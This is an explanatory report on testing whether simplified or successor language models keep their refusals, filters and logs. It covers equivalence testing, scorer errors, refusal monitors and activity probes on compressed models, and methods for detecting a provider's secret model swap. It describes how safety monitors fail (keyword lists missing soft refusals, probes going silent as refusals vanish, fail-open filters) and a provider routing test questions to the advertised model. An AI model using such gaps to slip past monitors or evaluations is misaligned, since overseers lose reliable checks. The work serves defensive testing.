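Customers often add their own constraints to a provider's model, and these can be lost when the provider retires the model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. A pharmacy that had fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to decline questions about changing a prescribed dose, for example, would lose that version on 14 January 2027. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform eight days earlier, and after that the pharmacy couldn't train the same behaviour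 into a replacement there. It would have to write the rule into a system prompt or a filter and test whether that works as well as the training did.

Prompts can disappear too. Some customers store theirs with OpenAI as reusable prompt objects, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 30 November 2026. Those customers have to move the text into their own programs. OpenAI's platform for running tests closes on the same day, after a month in which existing tests are read-only. Customers who have not saved their results elsewhere by then may lose the evidence of how an old model behaved, shortly before several old models are retired.

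There are few documented cases of a replacement silently removing a filter or a log. The Grok incident is the clearest public example of a failure involving retired code, but that update added instructions to the system rather than removing a safeguard. OpenAI's replacement of its moderation models shows how a filter could be lost. These models label text as harmful or harmless, and a customer's software can block whatever they flag. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI shut down the older text-moderation models and recommended a newer one, omni-moderation. A program that still called an old model would then get an error. If its developer had written it to let messages through whenever the moderation check failed, the filter would stop working while the chat carried on as usual. No customer is publicly known to have lost a filter this way.

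Outsiders would rarely notice if a filter went missing. Its absence changes only the replies it would have blocked, and most users never trigger a filter. A user who gets a harmful reply can't tell whether the filter was absent or made a mistake. The model's own refusals may also catch many of the same requests, so the loss could stay hidden until a later change weakens those refusals.

A missing log is even harder to detect because it doesn't change the model's replies. An empty log can look the same to the company as a day with nothing to record. If nobody checks for gaps, the company may discover the loss only when an investigator asks for the records, and by then it can't recover them. xAI learned of its fault within hours because Grok posts in public and the posts were shocking. If the same update had switched off a log instead, users would have had nothing to report.

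## How to test a simplified model before it replaces the original

An operator has to compare a simplified model with its original while both can still run, because a model that is gone can't produce new replies. The steps below are for changes to the weights, such as rounding or merging, but most also work when an operator gives an agent a new summariser or moves to a successor model.

### What to write down first

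A label such as "4-bit Llama" can refer to several different models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compressed the same models five times each with GPTQ and AWQ, guiding the rounding each time with a different random sample from the same body of text. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

The scoring rule can affect a test result as much as the build does. One model's score on mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from its replies. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight chat models with fewer than two billion weights. On one set of questions, the 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B scored 9.8 points higher than the original under one scoring rule and 13.6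 points lower under another.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact file, with its method, precision and sample text | Another build with the same label behaves differently |
| Prompt template and system prompt | The copy refuses in one format and complies in another |
| Temperature, random seed and maximum reply length | Chance variation or a cut-off reply looks like an effect of compression |
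| Number and order of requests that run together | Some 8-bit models change their answers with the batch |
| Judge model and its version | A new judge looks like a change in the model |
| Every raw reply | Nobody can score the test again |

### Which prompts to send

The test should include both plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, since some models lose refusals on only one of the two. It should also include harmless requests, to measure wrong refusals. Abbas and colleagues sent 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording to their eight models. With 4-bit rounding, the average share of wrong refusals barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

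The tests need open-ended prompts because a model can pass a multiple-choice bias test and still write stereotypes, as Ferrara found. They also need several languages, because the small R1 models looked worse than their starting points in English but had mixed results in Chinese. If a tester translates 100 requests into five languages, the 500 prompts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request in English will often refuse it in French too. The statistics should treat all versions of a request, including repeated runs of the same prompt, as one unit.

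Conversations with several turns are harder to compare because the two models' replies diverge, and after a few turns the models are answering different messages. A tester can record conversations with the original and replay them, so that both models receive identical text before the last message. Having each model also hold whole conversations with the same scripted user would show whether small differences build up. For an agent, some of these conversations should contain a standing instruction from the user and run long enough to trigger compaction, which also tests whether a safeguard such as constraint pinning works with the new model.

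### Setting the limit before seeing the replies

No two versions of a model behave identically, so the tester has to decide how much change is acceptable. Statisticians call this limit the equivalence margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how agent software changes a model's safety scores, uses 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. It also notes that 2 points mean something different for a model that starts at 98% than for one that starts at 70%.

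It is better to base the limit on how many more harmful answers it would permit. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a limit of 2 percentage points permits up to 200 more harmful answers a month. That may be tolerable for rude jokes but not for instructions on making a nerve agent, so an operator can set a stricter limit for the most dangerous subjects or reject a build after a single confirmed failure on those subjects.

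The tester should write the limit down before generating any replies. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose a limit that the copy happens to meet after seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its limits from the data afterwards, and states that they rule out effects above a certain size but don't establish that two versions are the same. In one of its experiments, with 33 items, the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

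### Rerunning the original

Before comparing two models, the tester should run the original twice on the same prompts and count how many labels change. In the SafeStart study, rerunning the original models changed up to 12.5% of labels but barely changed the overall rate. If a compressed copy changes about as many labels as a rerun does, and equally in both directions, there is no sign of a shift.

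The copy also needs a rerun, because compression can make a model less stable. Abbas and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to SmolLM2-1.7B in groups of eight, then sent them again in a different order. One reply from the 16-bit original changed between refusal and compliance, compared with 35 from the 8-bit copy. For Gemma-3-1B, the numbers were 7 and 50.

The 8-bit method in this test, LLM.int8(), rounds the model's internal activity as well as its weights. Rounding the activity turns some of the tiny numerical differences between batches into different answers. The problem disappeared when the researchers kept the activity at 16 bits, and it didn't occur with NF4, a 4-bit method that rounds only the weights.

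The overall refusal rate varied much less than individual replies did. The 8-bit SmolLM2 refused 9.2 percentage points more often than the original in one order and 10.0 points more often in the other. A tester can therefore trust the shift in the rate, but a changed reply is not necessarily a weakness that rounding caused. Abbas and colleagues recommend sending requests one at a time, or at least grouping them the same way for every version.

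### Two invented examples

Suppose a tester sets a limit of 3 points and compares a 4-bit copy with its original. Both examples in this table are invented.

| | Large test | Small test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 500 | 100 |
| Original refused, copy answers | 30 | 6 |
| Original answered, copy refuses | 12 | 3 |
| Replies that changed label | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| Change in harmful compliance (points) | +3.6 | +3.0 |
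| p-value | 0.008 | 0.51 |
| 90% interval for the change (points) | +1.5 to +5.7 | −1.9 to +7.9 |

In the large test, 42 replies changed label. If compression had no tendency in either direction, each change would be like a coin toss. Call the larger count b and the smaller one c. The chance of a split at least as uneven as this one is

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

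McNemar's test compares the 30 replies whose label changed in one direction with the 12 that changed in the other. It gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the rise is unlikely to be chance and the copy fails. The test ignores the 458 replies that kept their label, because they carry no information about the direction of change.

In the small test, p is 0.51, so the tester can truthfully report "no significant difference". But a test with ten prompts would almost always give that result, whatever the copy was like. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, so a high value can mean that nothing changed or that the test was too small to detect a change.

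The interval separates these two possibilities. With n prompts, the change is d = (b − c)/n, and a 90% interval for it is approximately

$$d\pm1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

In the small test, the range runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 7.9. The tester can't approve the copy, because the true rise could be more than twice the limit, and can't conclude that it is worse, because the range includes no change.

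Showing that two models are the same for practical purposes requires the whole interval to lie within the limit, here −3 to +3. This is called equivalence testing, and it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to approve the copy. A copy can still pass if it has a real but small difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one agent set-up changed safety scores by a statistically significant amount, but the change was provably smaller than 2 points.

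Most published comparisons are too small to show whether a simplified model is as accurate as the original. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of accuracy between original and quantized models from public test records. For 69% of the older copies, mostly made by volunteers, the results established neither that the copy was within 2 points of the original's accuracy nor that the two differed. For newer copies from a commercial vendor, the share was 78%. The original and the copy had the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different sets of questions right.

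### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts depends on the limit m and on the share of replies that change label, which Singh writes as p_d:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\;p_d}{m^2}$$

With 9% of labels changing and a limit of 3 points, the formula gives about 620 prompts. Halving the limit quadruples that number. The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the prompts. By Singh's figures, a test needs 2,164 questions on MMLU and only 749 on the much harder GPQA, because compressed models change more of their answers on MMLU. A tester can estimate p_d, the share of labels that change, from a pilot run of about 100 prompts.

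Singh's figure of an 80% chance that the formula approves a copy that is truly the same is correct if the tester wants to rule out only a rise. If the tester also wants to rule out a fall, which could mean that the copy refuses too much, the chance is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which increases the number of prompts by about 39%, to 860 in this example.

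Both figures apply only if the copy is exactly as safe as the original. If its true compliance rate is 1 point higher, only 2 points remain before the limit, and the tester needs about 1,400 prompts to rule out a rise beyond it. A tester who can't run that many should report the interval and call the result inconclusive.

Singh's figures come from tests with right and wrong answers. The same arithmetic works for refusals because each reply also gets one of two labels, but the tester has to measure the rates of change for refusals rather than reuse Singh's. The formula also assumes that every label is correct.

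### Checking the labels by hand

An automatic scorer makes mistakes, and a paired comparison can cope with them as long as the scorer makes them equally often on both models. Suppose the original truly refuses a share r₁ of the requests and the copy a share r₂. Let h be the share of true refusals that the scorer recognises and a the share of other replies that it wrongly calls refusals, again with 1 for the original and 2 for the copy. It follows from Abbas and colleagues' analysis that the measured change in refusal is

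$$(h_2-h_1)\,r_2+(a_2-a_1)(1-r_2)+(h_1-a_1)(r_2-r_1)$$

The last term is the true change, reduced by the scorer's errors. The first two are zero if the scorer is equally good on both models. In an invented example, both models refuse 90% of requests, and the scorer never mistakes an answer for a refusal. If it recognises 95% of the original's refusals but only 75% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently, the measured refusal rate falls by 18 percentage points even though the true rate is the same.

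Abbas and colleagues checked their own results for this problem. Their first scorer searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 stock refusal phrases. In a sample that two people had labelled, it found only a third of the refusals, because one family of models used a curly apostrophe that the list didn't include and some refusals came after a long introduction. The sample deliberately included many such cases, so the scorer did better on ordinary replies.

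As measured by a corrected scorer, 4-bit rounding lowered the refusal rate by 4.7 points on average. By human labels, 2.6 of those points were harmful replies, 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm, and 1.1 were refusals the scorer had missed. Refusals did fall, but the measured drop was nearly twice the rise in harmful replies.

Even this estimate is uncertain, because it assumes that the scorer errs equally often at both precisions, and there were too few labelled replies to test that. The two people also agreed only moderately before they discussed their labels. The researchers suggest labelling both models' replies wherever the outcome changed. A good sample would include all of those, plus some unchanged ones to catch mistakes the scorer makes on both versions. The labellers should not know which model wrote which reply.

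A second automatic judge is an easier check to run. In a study of compressed key–value caches, Xu and colleagues gave 200 replies to two judge models from different developers. The judges agreed on 93.0% of the replies, and the 14 disagreements split evenly, seven in each direction. This makes a one-sided error by either judge less likely, though both could still make the same mistakes.

### Whether old monitors work on the new copy

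Operators often run monitors alongside a model, such as a program that counts refusals or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. These monitors were built and tuned on the original model, so they need to be tested separately on the simplified one.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, compared several refusal monitors on the same replies. They sent 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each after about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler. They repeated the test with a key–value cache that kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the text.

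| Measure | Full cache | Shortened cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to a keyword list | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals according to a trained classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals according to a second judge model | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Correct answers to mathematics questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

An operator who used only the keyword monitor would conclude that compression had removed nearly a fifth of the refusals. A person checked the 56 replies on which the keyword list and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, in which the model declined to help without using a stock phrase. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose weights were also rounded to 4 bits, the refusal rate measured by keywords fell from 96% to 39%, while the rate measured by the classifier stayed at 100%.

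The disagreement disappeared without the filler text, and also with SnapKV, a method that chooses more carefully which cache entries to keep. On a different set of harmful requests, the keyword count and the classifier's count both fell by 4.5 points, which suggests a small real loss. A keyword monitor can therefore raise a false alarm in one set-up and a justified one in another. It can also miss a failure, since a reply may open with a disclaimer and then comply, as many did in Kaya's tests.

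Probes of internal activity have a different weakness. In the compressed requests that Nguyen and Lin tested, the refusal signal disappeared along with the refusals, so a monitor based on this signal would stop raising alarms just as the model stopped refusing.

*Silent Alarm* tests a probe for comparing a model at different precisions. The probe reads the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and translates it into the words the model is most ready to use. It then counts how many of them are about danger, illegality or refusal. The score is the chance that a harmful prompt produces more such words than a harmless prompt with alarming wording. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

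In one study, researchers tested six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the score by at most about 0.01. At 4 bits, the score changed little in four models, fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, and rose from 0.593 to 0.679 in a model whose refusal direction had been removed. The researchers think that rounding partly erased that precise edit, much as it can undo unlearning.

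Changes in the probe's results did not match changes in the models' behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B recognised danger less well at 4 bits, but the share of its replies that a separate grader called harmful fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. The researchers also counted words that signal willingness to help, which shifted towards harmful prompts at 4 bits in the three ordinary Qwen models. They call a rise in compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models. Their behavioural results don't support this, because the share of harmful replies did not rise at 4 bits in any of the six models. They recommend the probe as a first screen before behavioural tests and say that passing it does not certify that a model is safe.

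A tester can check a monitor on a new copy by running it on the replies from the comparison and using the human labels to measure how many harmful replies it misses and how often it flags safe ones. If either number is much worse than on the original, the monitor needs a new threshold or retraining.

### Detecting a swap from outside

Many people use a model through a provider's API and can't see its weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the risk that a provider secretly serves a cheaper version than the one it advertises. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or mix replies from both models.

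If the original's weights are public, an outsider can run a copy and compare its replies with the provider's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the provider, once each, and generate 100 replies to each prompt on their own copy. They score every reply by how predictable its words are under the original model. If the provider's reply scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.73. The ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the two models are the same, and tend to bunch together if they differ.

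The test is much better at finding 4-bit copies than 8-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues measured the chance of detection, averaged over every share of requests a provider might send to the copy. For 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.64, 0.59 and 0.39 respectively. For 8-bit copies of the same models, it was 0.13, 0.05 and 0.05. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would score 0.05 even on an identical model.

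On real services, the method flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. In the researchers' own lab, it flagged the same model on a different type of GPU in 9% of trials. The test can't identify what caused the difference. An older method, which compares the text of the replies, flagged a Mistral service in every trial because the service left out the first space of each reply.

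Outsiders can't compare the weights of closed models, so they can only watch for changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary slightly between requests, the test averages them over many requests and checks whether the averages have changed more than chance would explain. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

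The researchers watched 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a quantized model, whose weights have been rounded, from an update to the provider's software. The researchers measured its sensitivity on models altered by extra training, deleted weights or added noise, but not on quantized models. The method also works only where the provider reveals probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of the services they could reach did so.

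*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes that requirement by searching for prompts where even a tiny change to a model sharply alters its replies. The method costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and the researchers tried it on 131 services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a public website that repeats such checks every few hours and shows which providers of the same model deviate from the rest.

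Any of these tests can miss a swapped model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to detect a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model. One type of question exposed the copy and another did not. Neither raised a false alarm on two runs of the 16-bit original. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers of commercial models. At one reseller, the replies sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed measurably from the official ones. The test found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro at three resellers, but the paper warns that this doesn't prove they served the real model.

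An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the new version is less safe. A customer who depends on a provider's refusals should therefore save a set of harmful and harmless prompts, along with the model's replies, on the day they approve it. After an alarm, they can send the prompts again and count how many replies changed from refusal to answer and how many from answer to refusal. The saved replies also help with later complaints, because the EU's rules require providers of high-risk systems to keep documents but not the model itself.

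### What providers report and what rules ask for

Public claims about compressed models rarely meet the standard described here. Singh examined 16 statements that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, official model pages and software vendors' documentation. None gave a limit set in advance, and none released the individual answers for the tests behind the claim. Ten described the difference only with words such as "negligible". The statements concerned accuracy, and Singh doesn't claim any are false, but readers can't check them without that evidence. A claim about refusals would need the same evidence.

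Singh proposes a reporting standard for such claims: state the limit, run the equivalence test, report how many answers changed as well as the net difference, compare the number of questions with the number required, and publish every answer. For safety, the report should also name the precision of the tested copy, so that customers can tell whether the results describe the version they receive. A natural place for this detail is the system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model.

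Whether rules would require a new test after compression depends on what triggers them. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should update their risk assessment when a model changes materially. An operator who looks only at quality scores could decide that rounding is not a material change, and Kadadekar's builds show how wrong that can be. Large developers' own safety frameworks centre on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Compression rarely adds capabilities, so a 4-bit copy that no longer refuses harmful requests would not cross a new threshold.

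A clearer trigger would be any change to the weights or serving software that moves the model's compliance with harmful requests beyond a stated limit. A provider can apply this to models it hosts. With public weights, the person who makes the 4-bit copy is often a volunteer with no testing budget, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists. Developers could help by publishing their test prompts and the original model's replies with the weights, leaving out any dangerous replies. Anyone who rounds the weights could then compare their copy with the original without running the original.
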